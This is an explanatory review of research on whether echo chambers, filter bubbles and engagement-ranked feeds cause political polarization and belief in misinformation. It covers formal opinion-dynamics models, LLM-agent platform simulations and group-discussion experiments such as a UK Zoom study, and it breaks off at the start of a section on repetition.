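# Echo chambers, misinformation and partisan extremity: does reinforcing content cause polarization?

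## What is claimed and how it could be tested

An echo chamber is a setting in which a person meets mostly views like their own, whether because they chose it, because their friends think alike or because an algorithm picked the content. Many politicians, journalists and scholars think that echo chambers on social media make people more extreme in their politics and easier to mislead. Barack Obama told David Letterman in an interview that people who get all their information from algorithms on their phones end up in a bubble, and that this is "part of why our politics is so polarized right now". Barberá (2020), in *Social Media, Echo Chambers, and Political Polarization*, calls this view conventional wisdom, among academics as well as in popular accounts, and reviews much research that does not fit it.

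A filter bubble is an echo chamber that automated personalisation creates without the person choosing it. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but *Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation*, by Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues, distinguishes them because only "filter bubble" implies that software put someone there.

Polarization also covers two things that can change independently. Policy polarization is the distance between the two sides' positions on issues such as tax or immigration. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Ross Arguedas and colleagues report that, over the long run, policy polarization has declined in many countries while affective polarization has grown in some.

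### Where the idea comes from

Barberá traces the worry about online echo chambers to 1996, when Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson warned of "cyberbalkanization". They argued that the internet would help like-minded people in different places find one another, and that talking among themselves could then polarize their views further.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a psychological explanation for how reinforcing content could polarize people. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, drew on experiments in which people who lean the same way discuss an issue and tend to come out leaning further in that direction. For example, people who oppose the minimum wage tend to oppose it more firmly after talking to each other. Sunstein (2001), in *Republic.com*, applied this to the internet and imagined the "Daily Me", a personal newspaper with only the topics and opinions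 its reader likes. *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an excerpt from that book, argues that discussion is not necessary, because merely learning what others on one's own side think is enough. Applying the argument to social media depends heavily on this claim, since someone scrolling through a feed is mostly reading. Sunstein did not think that extreme views were necessarily wrong, and he gave the antislavery and civil rights movements as examples of extremism that did good.

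In *Echo Chamber* (2008), the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella studied Rush Limbaugh's talk radio show, Fox News and the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal*. They concluded that these outlets formed a protective enclave for conservatives, shielding them from other sources and encouraging strongly negative associations with political opponents. Audiences chose these outlets themselves, without an algorithm recommending them.

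Jamieson and Cappella defined an echo chamber as "a bounded, enclosed media space" that magnifies the messages inside it and insulates them from rebuttal. Ross Arguedas and colleagues point out that data from one platform can never show that a person meets this demanding standard, because someone with a very partisan Twitter feed may also watch the BBC. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that differences of this kind in what researchers measure are one reason reviews reach different conclusions about whether echo chambers exist.

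Eli Pariser, an activist who had run the campaign group MoveOn.org, added algorithms to the argument. His 2011 book gave the filter bubble its name. In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". His best-known example was his own Facebook feed. He told WNYC Studios that he had gone out of his way to befriend conservatives, but one day noticed that he had not seen any of them for a long time. Facebook had been tracking his clicks, and he clicked more on progressive links, so the algorithm was working from his own choices. Sunstein has also stressed choice. In an interview published by Harvard Law School, he said that freedom of choice can itself lead people to sort themselves into echo chambers.

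### Five links in a chain

The popular claim sounds like a single statement, but it contains at least five:

1. People see mostly like-minded content.
2. Algorithms produce this, and not only people's own choices.
3. Seeing such content makes people's views, or their hostility to the other party, more extreme.
4. It also makes them readier to believe and share sensational falsehoods.
5. Falsehoods, repeated often enough, lower institutional trust, which is confidence in bodies such as election authorities, courts, the press and health agencies.

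A like-minded source shares the reader's political side, and a cross-cutting source comes from the other side. Even a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, can fill up with like-minded sources. One cause is selective exposure, the tendency to choose content that agrees with what one already thinks. Another is homophily, the tendency to form ties with people like oneself, so a liberal whose friends are mostly liberals will see mostly liberal posts. An algorithmic feed orders posts, and adds posts from other accounts, by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, like or comment. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe a suspected feedback loop in which users engage with posts from their own side, the algorithm treats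 this as a sign of interest and shows them more of the same, and they engage with that too.

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intent of the person spreading them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, uses a similarly broad definition because motives are hard to prove. It also describes the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a repeated statement truer than a new one. This is the most obvious way for an echo chamber to make falsehoods believable. Believing and sharing need separate tests, though, because people sometimes share stories they know to be false, for entertainment or approval.

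Any of these links can hold while another fails, so good evidence for one doesn't do much to support the next. People might see mostly like-minded posts only because of whom they befriended, in which case changing the algorithm would do little. An algorithm might greatly narrow what people see without changing their opinions. Repetition might make a false claim more believable to everyone, including people with very mixed feeds. Trust in courts or health agencies might fall because of what party leaders say or what the institutions themselves do.

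### Measuring hostility

Most studies of affective polarization use a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, tells respondents that a rating above 50 means they feel favourable and warm towards a group, and 50 means they feel neither warm nor cold. Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that the average rating of the opposite party in live interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, while people's ratings of their own party stayed fairly stable. A low rating indicates coolness, which is weaker than hatred. Respondents may also be thinking of politicians and activists, rather than ordinary Republican voters, when they rate "the Republican Party".

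The usual yardstick for whether a two-point effect is large comes from Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* puts the gap between the average American partisan's ratings of their own party and the other party at 27.4 points in 1978 and 56.3 points in 2020. A straight line through all the survey years rises by 0.56 points a year, while a line joining only the first and last years rises by 0.7. Part of that difference may come from survey method, because the pandemic ruled out in-person interviews in 2020, and people who fill in the survey by themselves rate the other party roughly 6 to 8 points lower than people who talk to an interviewer. This matters because the American evidence comes mainly from one survey series, the American National Election Studies (ANES), as Tyler and Iyengar (2023) point out in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer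 Indicators of Affective Polarization*.

Piccardi and colleagues shifted people's warmth towards the other party by 2.11 points and described this as about three years of change in the United States. At a rate of 0.56 points a year, it would be nearly four years. Converting effects into years of change can distinguish months from decades, but it isn't precise enough for much more.

Researchers also report effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of an outcome across people, to compare outcomes measured on different scales. The gap had an SD of 26.7 points in 1978. The rise of 28.9 points since then is 1.08 SD, and one year of the trend is about 0.02 SD. An experiment with an effect of 0.1 SD would have moved people by 2.7 points on this scale, or nearly five years of the trend. The conversion is approximate because each study uses the spread in its own sample. With an SD of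 35 points, the same 2.7 points would be 0.08 SD.

With these units, we can also see how quickly effects shrink along a causal chain. As an invented example, suppose an algorithm raises like-minded exposure by 0.5 SD, and a 1 SD increase in exposure raises hostility by 0.1 SD. The algorithm then raises hostility by 0.05 SD through this route, even though both links are real.

### Choice or cause

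People with polarized attitudes report consuming more like-minded news. The echo chamber theory predicts this correlation, but reverse causation could also produce it. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) warn in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the correlation may be spurious, because people with extreme views are more likely to choose like-minded content in the first place.

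The two explanations can predict identical results. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, for example, 500 read a mostly like-minded feed and 500 read a mixed one.

In the "choice" world, the feeds do not change anyone's thermometer gap. Half of the 1,000 people are committed partisans with a gap of 70 points, and half are casual partisans with a gap of 30. Of the committed partisans, 400 pick the like-minded feed and 100 pick the mixed one. Of the casual partisans, 100 pick the like-minded feed and 400 pick the mixed one. The average gap is then (400 × 70 + 100 × 30) ÷ 500 = 62 points among readers of the like-minded feed and 38 among readers of the mixed feed.

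In the hypothetical case where the like-minded feed causes polarization, everyone starts with a gap of 38 points, and people get one feed or the other for reasons unrelated to politics. The like-minded feed then adds 24 points to the gap.

| World | How people get their feed | Average gap, like-minded feed | Average gap, mixed feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | They pick it | 62 | 38 | 24 |
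| Cause | They pick it | 62 | 38 | 24 |
| Choice | Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Cause | Coin toss | 62 | 38 | 24 |

A survey can measure only the top two rows, which are identical in the two worlds, and a bigger survey would only measure them more precisely. The coin toss distinguishes the two worlds. It puts about 250 committed and 250 casual partisans in each group, and it also evens out age, temperament and everything else nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the feed. Nyhan and colleagues did this with real Facebook users, who had an equal chance of being in either group and did not know which one they were in. The real world is probably a mixture of the two. If 20 of the 24 points came from choice and 4 from the feed, the experiment would measure the 4.

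Tracking a community's average extremity over time does not show whether its members became more extreme, because people leave. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study that follows the users of one Reddit forum through 27 political periods, the users who stay are those most resistant to changing their minds. Suppose a forum has 50 hardliners who score 80 on a scale of extremity and 50 moderates who score 40, for an average of 60. If half of the moderates leave, the average rises to 67 even though nobody has changed their mind.

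Researchers cannot randomize everything, so the evidence on the five links comes from formal models, laboratory and discussion experiments, field experiments on live platforms, natural experiments, surveys, tracking data on what people read and watch, and sock-puppet audits. In a natural experiment, some outside event changes what one group of people sees. A sock-puppet audit tests an algorithm using automated accounts that imitate users with known interests.

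### Averages, extremists and time

Most experiments report the effect on the average person, but people who worry about echo chambers are often concerned about a small minority. Suppose a feed turns 20 of its 10,000 users into fanatics, moving each of them 50 points up the polarization scale, and does nothing to the rest. The average moves by 0.1 points, or 0.004 SD. Nyhan and colleagues had 23,377 participants, and the smallest effect on affective polarization they could expect to detect was 0.019 SD, so they would have missed this change. On a platform as large as Facebook, such a change could still affect a great many people. Sunstein's argument was largely about this kind of minority. He claimed that some citizens, not most, would wall themselves off, and he thought this was enough to create serious social risks.

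A small average effect can still be harmful and can increase the number of people with extreme views. If views in a population follow a bell curve and the whole population shifts by 0.1 SD, the share of people more than two SDs above the original average rises from 2.3% to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter. An average effect near zero rules out this kind of growth in extremism, but a few people, say 20, could still become fanatics.

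Experiments also last minutes, weeks or at most a few months, while the theory is about years. Short-run effects can overstate what an intervention achieves. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments meant to reduce partisan animosity and found an average shift of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which decayed within two weeks. By the yardstick, that shift equals almost a decade of American polarization. Short-run effects can also be too small, if years of daily exposure add up to something that a few weeks cannot show. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture cumulative effects over years, or any effects Facebook had on its users before the experiment began. Their experiment also changed participants' feeds but not their friends' feeds, so it could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

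## Models of how reinforcement could produce extremes

In a formal model, each member of a hypothetical population starts with an opinion, and a rule determines how that opinion changes after contact with others. Researchers work out where the population's opinions end up, either by algebra or by running the rule thousands of times on a computer. Unlike in an experiment on a live platform, they can change everyone's feed at once and follow the effects over twenty simulated years.

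Most of these models represent an opinion on an issue as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 are opposite extremes and 0.5 is the middle. These models therefore mostly concern policy polarization, not affective polarization.

### Averaging

In the simplest model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and their contacts' opinions. Suppose a perfect echo chamber has four people on the same side, with opinions of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, who hear only one another and give all four opinions equal weight. After one round they all hold 0.75. The least committed member has become more extreme, the most extreme member has moderated, and the group's average has not changed.

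Unequal influence changes the end point. If all four give 70% of their weight to the member at 0.9 and 10% to each of the others, the group settles at 0.84. But an average can't exceed the highest number in it, so nobody in this echo chamber goes past 0.9.

Isolation still matters here because it preserves disagreement that contact would end, though it doesn't push either group outwards. Suppose there is a mirror-image group with opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If all eight people listen to one another equally, they all end up at 0.5. If the groups never talk, one stays at 0.75 and the other at 0.25.

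Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved a general version of this. They measured disagreement as the sum of squared differences in opinion between connected people, weighted by how much influence each pair have on each other. Averaging never raises that total, however strongly people prefer contacts like themselves. They list Sunstein's *Republic.com* among the works whose emphasis on homophily their result contradicts.

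### Ignoring opponents, swapping arguments

Some models change the averaging rule so that people ignore opinions too far from their own, which modellers call bounded confidence. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard versions. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, everyone simultaneously averages all the opinions within a fixed distance of their own. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two random people meet, and if their opinions are close enough, each moves part of the way towards the other.

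Suppose four people hold opinions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each listens only to opinions within 0.2 of their own. The first two settle at 0.25 and the other two at 0.75, and the pairs never influence each other. This can happen even if all four read the same mixed feed. If they listened to everyone, they would all end up at 0.5. In a very large population whose opinions start evenly spread, the Deffuant–Weisbuch model leads to full agreement only if people listen to opinions as far as half the scale from their own.

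Faster compromise also leaves more people stuck in extreme clusters. When people compromise in large steps rather than small ones, those with middling opinions don't stay in between long enough to draw in people from the edges. Even so, nobody moves beyond the range of opinions the population started with.

For reinforcement to produce extremes, a model's rule for changing opinions has to let people who agree make one another more extreme. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2013 model by Mäs and Flache that does this, building on the same research into group discussion that Sunstein used. Suppose Ann and Ben each know four arguments about a tax, three in favour and one against, and their objections are different. A person's opinion is the share of their arguments that are in favour, so both start at 0.75. When they talk, Ann replaces one of her arguments with one of Ben's. If she swaps her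 objection for a point in favour, she moves to 1, which is more extreme than where either of them started. She is just as likely to swap a point in favour for Ben's objection and drop to 0.5.

The outward moves can become permanent, though, because once the last objection has disappeared from a closed group, its members can't bring it back by talking to each other. The only stable outcomes in the basic model are everyone at the same extreme or two camps at opposite extremes, and two camps form only if people strongly prefer talking to those who agree with them. This model comes closest to the popular idea of an echo chamber, and discussion experiments can test it directly.

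In other models, people shift away from opinions very distant from their own. Contact with opponents creates the extremes in these models, and an echo chamber would protect against them.

### Biased assimilation

Dandekar and colleagues kept averaging in their model but changed how people weigh what they hear. They drew on a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people with opposing views became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence. People tend to accept evidence that suits them and look for faults in the rest, a pattern psychologists call biased assimilation.

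In the model, x is a person's current opinion, s is the average opinion of their contacts, w is the weight they give their own opinion, and b is the strength of their bias. If the contacts together have a weight of 1, the rule is:

new opinion = (w·x + xᵇ·s) ÷ (w + xᵇ·s + (1 − x)ᵇ·(1 − s))

When b is 0, this is ordinary averaging. Suppose someone has an opinion of 0.7, a self-weight of 1 and a bias b of 1, and their contacts' opinions average 0.7. The numerator is 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.19, and the denominator is 1 + 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.58. The new opinion is 1.19 ÷ 1.58, or about 0.75.

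| Average opinion of contacts | New opinion without bias (b = 0) | New opinion with bias (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

With this much bias, contacts who agree with the person make the person's opinion more extreme, which averaging cannot do. If the contacts stay at 0.7, the person reaches about 0.90 after five rounds. Balanced contacts leave the person's opinion unchanged, and contacts on the other side moderate it much less than they would without bias.

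A stronger bias makes the mix of contacts matter less. With b = 2, balanced contacts move the person from 0.70 to 0.73, and the person would eventually reach 1. Even if the contacts average 0.3, on the opposite side of the midpoint, anyone who starts above 0.7 still drifts towards 1.

Dandekar and colleagues then put two equal camps with mirror-image starting opinions into one network. They defined homophily, h, as how many times likelier a person is to have a tie to someone in their own camp than to someone in the other. If the bias b is 1 or more, the camps go to opposite extremes, even when homophily is slight. If b is below 2 ÷ (h + 1), everyone ends up at 0.5. For values of b in between, the camps settle at two different fixed opinions. When b = 0.5, for example, the camps merge only if ties within a camp are less than three times as likely as ties across camps. In this model, echo chambers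 therefore affect the outcome mainly when bias is mild.

### Clusters that help stories spread

People usually hear a false story from a few others and either pass it on or don't, rather than averaging opinions about it. Törnberg (2018), in *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, modelled this with a network of 100 people who had eight contacts each on average. A person adopts the story once more than a certain share of their contacts have adopted it. With a threshold of 0.27, someone with eight contacts adopts it once three of them have, because two out of eight is only 0.25.

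Törnberg simulated a story spreading through a network of 100 people, 20 of whom formed a cluster. He varied how many of the cluster's ties to outsiders he replaced with ties inside the cluster. Each run started with one random member of the cluster and all of that person's contacts believing the story. He counted the story as viral if more than half of the network adopted it. It went viral in about 65% of runs without any clustering, and in more than 85% when he replaced about 60% of the outside ties.

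The cluster helps the story spread because its members share friends, so someone inside it soon hears the story from three people. The whole cluster then adopts it and can persuade outsiders. When Törnberg turned more than 70% of the ties inwards, the story's chance of going viral fell quickly, probably because too few ties were left to carry it out. The cluster helped even more if its members were easier to convince than other people. Törnberg found a similar pattern in networks built from politicians' retweets in several countries.

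Every story in the model starts inside the cluster, and a true story from a close-knit community would get the same boost as a false one. Still, the model shows that an echo chamber could affect what people outside it believe, so a study of its members alone could miss part of the harm.

### Polarization without isolation

Törnberg's *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) later proposed a different mechanism, in which digital media polarize people by putting them in contact with others beyond their local circle. Each simulated person has a permanent party and several other traits, such as religion or taste in sport, which start out random. People repeatedly pick a contact, usually one similar to themselves, and copy one of that contact's traits. They never change a trait to differ from an opponent.

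The model's outcome is partisan sorting, meaning how well a person's party predicts their other traits. It is the average share of traits that members of the same party have in common, minus the average share that members of different parties have in common. A score of 0 means that knowing someone's party does not help to guess their other traits. A score of 1 means that members of each party have identical traits and share none with the other party.

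Walsh (2022), in *Science Corner*, ran Törnberg's published code and found very little sorting when people copied only their neighbours, but much more when half or all of their contacts came from anywhere in the network. *Social media polarizes politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), a University of Amsterdam press release, gives the example of a Mississippi Republican who may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. Neighbours who copy each other become alike whatever their party. Once Mississippi Republicans can copy Republicans everywhere, their other traits start to line up with their vote. Törnberg's theory is that this causes hostility, because people who vote differently are no longer on the same side about football or church.

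The prediction affects how to interpret evidence that echo chambers are rare. In an interview for *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division* (2022), Törnberg criticised Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Facebook's owner Meta, for concluding from thin evidence of echo chambers that social media does not polarize. Social media could polarize through some other mechanism.

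However, Komuro (2025) points out in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics* that the effect depends on strong homophily, meaning that people mostly copy others like themselves. In Komuro's version of the model, the chance of copying someone depends on their similarity raised to the 32nd power, so a contact who matches a person on five points out of seven is about 1,260 times as likely to influence them as one who matches on four. People in the model can meet anyone, but they learn almost entirely from those very similar to themselves, which is a kind of echo chamber too. The model also measures sorting rather than dislike, and the link between the two comes from other research.

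*How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* reaches a similar prediction with a model that assumes hostility between the parties. People in the model trust the choices of their own side and distrust those of the other. If distrust is stronger than trust, agreement across the whole population becomes impossible, and more exposure to the other party makes a split more likely.

### The recommender feedback loop

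A recommendation algorithm can add to these processes by choosing whose posts people see. The loop that Piccardi and colleagues describe runs through a user's own engagement. When a platform ranks stories by popularity, one reader's clicks also change what the next reader sees:

1. The platform shows a reader a ranked list of stories.
2. The reader clicks on one, usually near the top and usually from their own side.
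3. The reader may also like or share it. People with extreme views do this more often.
4. The platform treats clicks, likes and shares as popularity and moves popular stories up.
5. The next reader sees the new ranking and tends to click on whatever has risen.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) modelled this loop in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. A click adds one point to a story's popularity, and a like adds a bonus. The platform chooses the size of the bonus and how much to personalize rankings. Without personalization, everyone sees the same ranking. With full personalization, left, centre and right readers each see a ranking based only on their own group's behaviour.

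An invented example shows how this favours extremes. Suppose a click adds 1 point to a story's score and a like adds 100, and that extreme readers like 40% of the stories they click on while moderate readers like 10%. A click from an extreme reader is then worth 41 points on average, and a click from a moderate is worth 11. Extreme right-wing readers therefore have almost four times as much influence per click on the right-wing ranking as moderate right-wing readers, who see the same ranking.

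D'Ignazi and colleagues used one experiment to estimate how people behave, then ran the full feedback loop with hundreds of participants. When the ranking gave a strong bonus for likes and was strongly personalized, people clicked on more extreme stories than under a neutral ranking, and the clicks of left and right readers were further apart. The experiment changed both settings together, and only the simulations separated their effects. The experiment also measured what people read, not what they came to believe.

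Whether a recommendation algorithm polarizes people can depend on how it chooses what to recommend. Dandekar and colleagues compared simple algorithms that recommend "red" and "blue" books. One always recommends the book most closely connected to the person's collection. If 60% of someone's books are red, it recommends a red book, so the collection gets redder even if the person has no bias. Two others pick a random book the person owns and recommend a similar one. These polarize only people who are already more likely to accept books in their majority colour.

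Starnini and colleagues report mixed results from models of algorithmic filtering. Filters that favour like-minded contacts usually make disagreement last longer, but in one model they kept the media from drawing people to extremes. The result depends on how people change their minds. If contact with opponents pushes people further from their opponents' views, a filter that hides opponents reduces polarization.

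Whether reinforcing content causes polarization also depends on what counts as polarization. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a platform decides who sees whose posts, and each user wants to act on their own leanings while staying close to what others do. Polarization here means the spread of everyone's actions. Under some conditions, showing each side only the other side's posts produces a wider spread than full segregation does.

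This happens because segregated users see the same posts as the rest of their side, so they act alike. If they instead see the other side's posts plus their own, members of the same side have different information and act differently. Suppose that under segregation everyone on the left chooses 4 and everyone on the right chooses 6. With crossed feeds, the left might split evenly between 2 and 7, and the right between 3 and 8. The gap between the two sides' averages falls from 2 to 1, but the typical distance from the overall average rises from 1 to 2.5. Someone worried about hostile camps would probably prefer the crossed feeds, even though they produce more polarization by this definition.

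### Simulated platforms

Instead of giving simulated users fixed rules, researchers can use language models to have them write posts and choose whom to follow. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulates a platform with 500 such users, whose ages, parties and interests came from ANES respondents. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini. Over 10,000 steps, users wrote posts about news headlines, reposted and followed one another.

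Segregation appeared quickly. About 92% of follows stayed within a user's own political group. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts (correlations of about 0.1). Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes, each stronger than a commercial platform would be likely to make.

| Change | Segregation of follows | Other effects |
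|---|---|---|
| Show recommended posts in chronological order | No improvement | Followers spread much more evenly, but extremity and influence became more closely linked |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | The most-followed user had about 132 followers instead of 203 |
| Boost posts from the other party | Little change | Users still engaged mainly with their own side |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | Down from about 92% to 87% | Extreme users had less of an advantage, but attention was slightly more concentrated |
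| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Users followed and reposted somewhat more |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But their basic platform had a simple one, because half of each user's timeline consisted of popular posts from accounts the user did not follow. The chronological test is better evidence for their conclusion, since it removed the popularity ranking and segregation stayed just as high. The simulation models who follows whom but keeps users' politics fixed, so it cannot show whether segregation makes anyone more extreme.

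It is also unclear whether language models choose accounts as people do or as a stereotype of a partisan would. The same two researchers reviewed the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) and found that many studies checked their simulations only by judging whether they seemed believable. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which simulated 13,835 users, compared the effects of one of its three interventions, adding news posts to feeds, with those in a study of real people. The effects went in the same direction, which is encouraging for predictions about engagement with news but doesn't validate a simulation of whom people follow.

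### What a model can establish

A model can prove that a mechanism is sufficient. If people weigh evidence as Dandekar and colleagues assume, with a bias parameter b of at least 1, two camps with even slight homophily will go to opposite extremes. A model can also show a gap in an argument, and the averaging model shows one in the argument that isolation by itself makes people extreme.

The model cannot prove that real people follow its rule. Two hostile camps could form because people swap arguments with allies, discount opponents' evidence or recoil from opponents, and a survey that finds two camps fits all three explanations. In *The complexity of polarization*, de Marchi (2022) similarly objects that a different model may be too simple to identify the cause policymakers would need to act on.

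The rules do differ in what they predict for someone at 0.70 who starts hearing a balanced mix of views. Averaging moves them to 0.60, biased assimilation leaves them at 0.70 or pushes them outwards, and recoil pushes them outwards if the opposing views are distant enough. Experiments can compare these predictions. They are also needed to set the timescale, because the model doesn't specify how long a round lasts. Five rounds of biased assimilation took the person in the example from 0.70 to 0.90, but a round could be an afternoon of scrolling or four years.

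## Discussion experiments with like-minded groups

Psychologists use the term group polarization for the tendency of like-minded people to lean further the same way after discussing an issue. This effect is the basis for models in which allies push one another outwards. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published an early demonstration with French students, who mostly admired Charles de Gaulle and had a poor opinion of Americans. After discussing both in groups, they admired de Gaulle more and thought worse of Americans. Other experiments have found similar shifts in jury decisions and in attitudes to risk.

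*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, describes an experiment with people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, which widened the gap between them. Members of each group also agreed with one another more after the discussion.

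However, nobody in the Colorado study discussed these issues with opponents, so the study can't show whether the groups' like-mindedness caused the shift or whether people's views would also have hardened if they had argued with the other side.

### Why agreement might push people outwards

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations, and all of them could be true at once.

The simplest explanation for why like-minded groups become more extreme after discussion is that members hear new arguments, nearly all of which support the view they already hold. Suppose six opponents of a policy each know two objections that the others don't, and all six know the same single point in its favour. If they share everything, each goes from two objections to twelve but still knows only one point in favour. This can happen without anyone reasoning badly, though biased assimilation, the habit of accepting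 evidence that suits one's own side, would make the effect stronger.

People also want the group to think well of them, so they may move towards whatever view seems to dominate, or slightly past it to show that they are especially committed. If everyone tries to be a little more committed than the average member, the average rises. This could happen without anyone hearing a new argument. But people aren't only trying to impress the group. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), the journal version of the Colorado study, reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme after discussion.

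Finally, agreement may make people more confident. Someone who leans against a policy but isn't sure may answer a survey cautiously, say 4 out of 10. After hearing five others reach the same conclusion, they may feel safe answering 2.

These explanations have different implications for someone reading a feed. If people become more extreme because they hear new arguments, a feed could polarize a silent reader, but only while it keeps supplying arguments they haven't heard. If they become more extreme because they grow more confident in their views, repeated posts making the same point could still have an effect. If they become more extreme mainly because they want approval, the effect should be weaker for someone who never posts and has no audience.

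### Labour and Conservative supporters on Zoom

*The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, 2023) compared like-minded groups with mixed ones, which the Colorado study had not done. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in England, and paid them £3 for a first survey and £20 for a Zoom session in autumn 2021. Everyone watched a five-minute video about the Conservative government's New Plan for Immigration, which aimed to remove more asylum seekers who had arrived illegally, restrict their access to benefits and speed up appeals. Most participants then discussed the plan for 30 minutes in 86 groups of six to eight. Some groups contained supporters of only one party, and others had equal numbers from each.

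The researchers assigned people to groups by the alphabetical order of their first names on the session's attendance list, which is unrelated to their politics. A facilitator asked each person for a brief opinion and then intervened only to keep the conversation going. Nobody told the participants who supported which party, but most worked it out. In same-party groups, 77% of Conservatives and 94% of Labour supporters thought that most of their group voted as they did, compared with about 20% of people in mixed groups.

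Participants rated the plan from 0 to 10 before and after the session. Conservatives started at an average of 7.8 and Labour supporters at 2.2, a gap of 5.6 points. The table shows the change in support, compared with the change among supporters of the same party in mixed groups.

| Condition | Conservatives | Labour supporters | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-party discussion | +0.54 | −0.65 | +1.19 |
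| Mixed discussion (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Video without discussion | −0.15 | +0.24 | −0.39 |

Same-party discussion widened the gap between the two sides by about 1.2 points relative to mixed discussion, about a fifth of the original gap. That is a large effect for a half-hour discussion among strangers, especially on an issue where they had little room to move further apart.

### Hardening or softening

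A difference between same-party and mixed groups could arise because the same-party groups became more extreme, because the mixed groups became more moderate, or both. People who worry about echo chambers are mostly worried about the first.

On policy, the difference between same-party and mixed groups seems to come from same-party discussion hardening people's views. Compared with participants who only watched the video, the parties ended up 1.58 points further apart in the same-party groups and 0.39 points further apart in the mixed groups. If talking to opponents had moderated people, the parties should have ended up closer together in the mixed groups than among those who only watched. But only 66 people watched without discussing, 20 of them Conservatives, and their differences from the mixed groups on this scale were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison gives no sign that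 mixed discussion softened policy views, but it couldn't have detected a modest softening.

The gap in thermometer ratings of the two parties grew by 1.97 points in the same-party groups and shrank by 3.2 points in the mixed groups. The total difference of about 5 points is a little less than a quarter of an SD, and about 60% of it came from the decrease in the mixed groups.

The 5-point total is more reliable than this split. Random assignment makes the two kinds of group comparable, but each group's own change also includes other influences between the surveys. One likely influence is regression to the mean, the tendency of people who give an extreme answer to give a less extreme one when asked again. If that had reduced everyone's gap by one point, discussion itself would have added about 3 points in same-party groups and removed about 2 in mixed ones.

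At the American trend of 0.56 points a year, the full 5 points would equal about nine years of polarization, and the 1.97 points about three and a half. The smaller figure is closer to what an echo chamber adds, because the larger one includes the benefit of talking with opponents, which many people would never otherwise have done.

Hobolt and colleagues attribute the effect on affective polarization mainly to Labour supporters. Their evidence comes chiefly from extra questions, such as whether participants feel angry when people praise the other party. Same-party discussion changed Labour supporters' answers to these questions but had no visible effect on Conservatives'. On the thermometer, the effect was nearly the same size for both parties, but it was statistically significant only for Labour supporters. The discussion groups included fewer Conservatives (283) than Labour supporters (375),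 which makes an effect of the same size harder to detect among Conservatives.

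## Experiments on repetition and belief in false claims

Discussing a policy with allies can harden people's opinions of it without making them believe anything false. Psychologists study belief in false claims in separate experiments, most of which show people trivia statements or headlines and ask how true each one is. An echo chamber could affect these judgments by repeating a claim, supplying claims that suit the reader's side, surrounding the reader with people who pass such claims on, or making the reader angry. Some of these mechanisms would work just as well on someone with a very mixed feed.

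### Repetition

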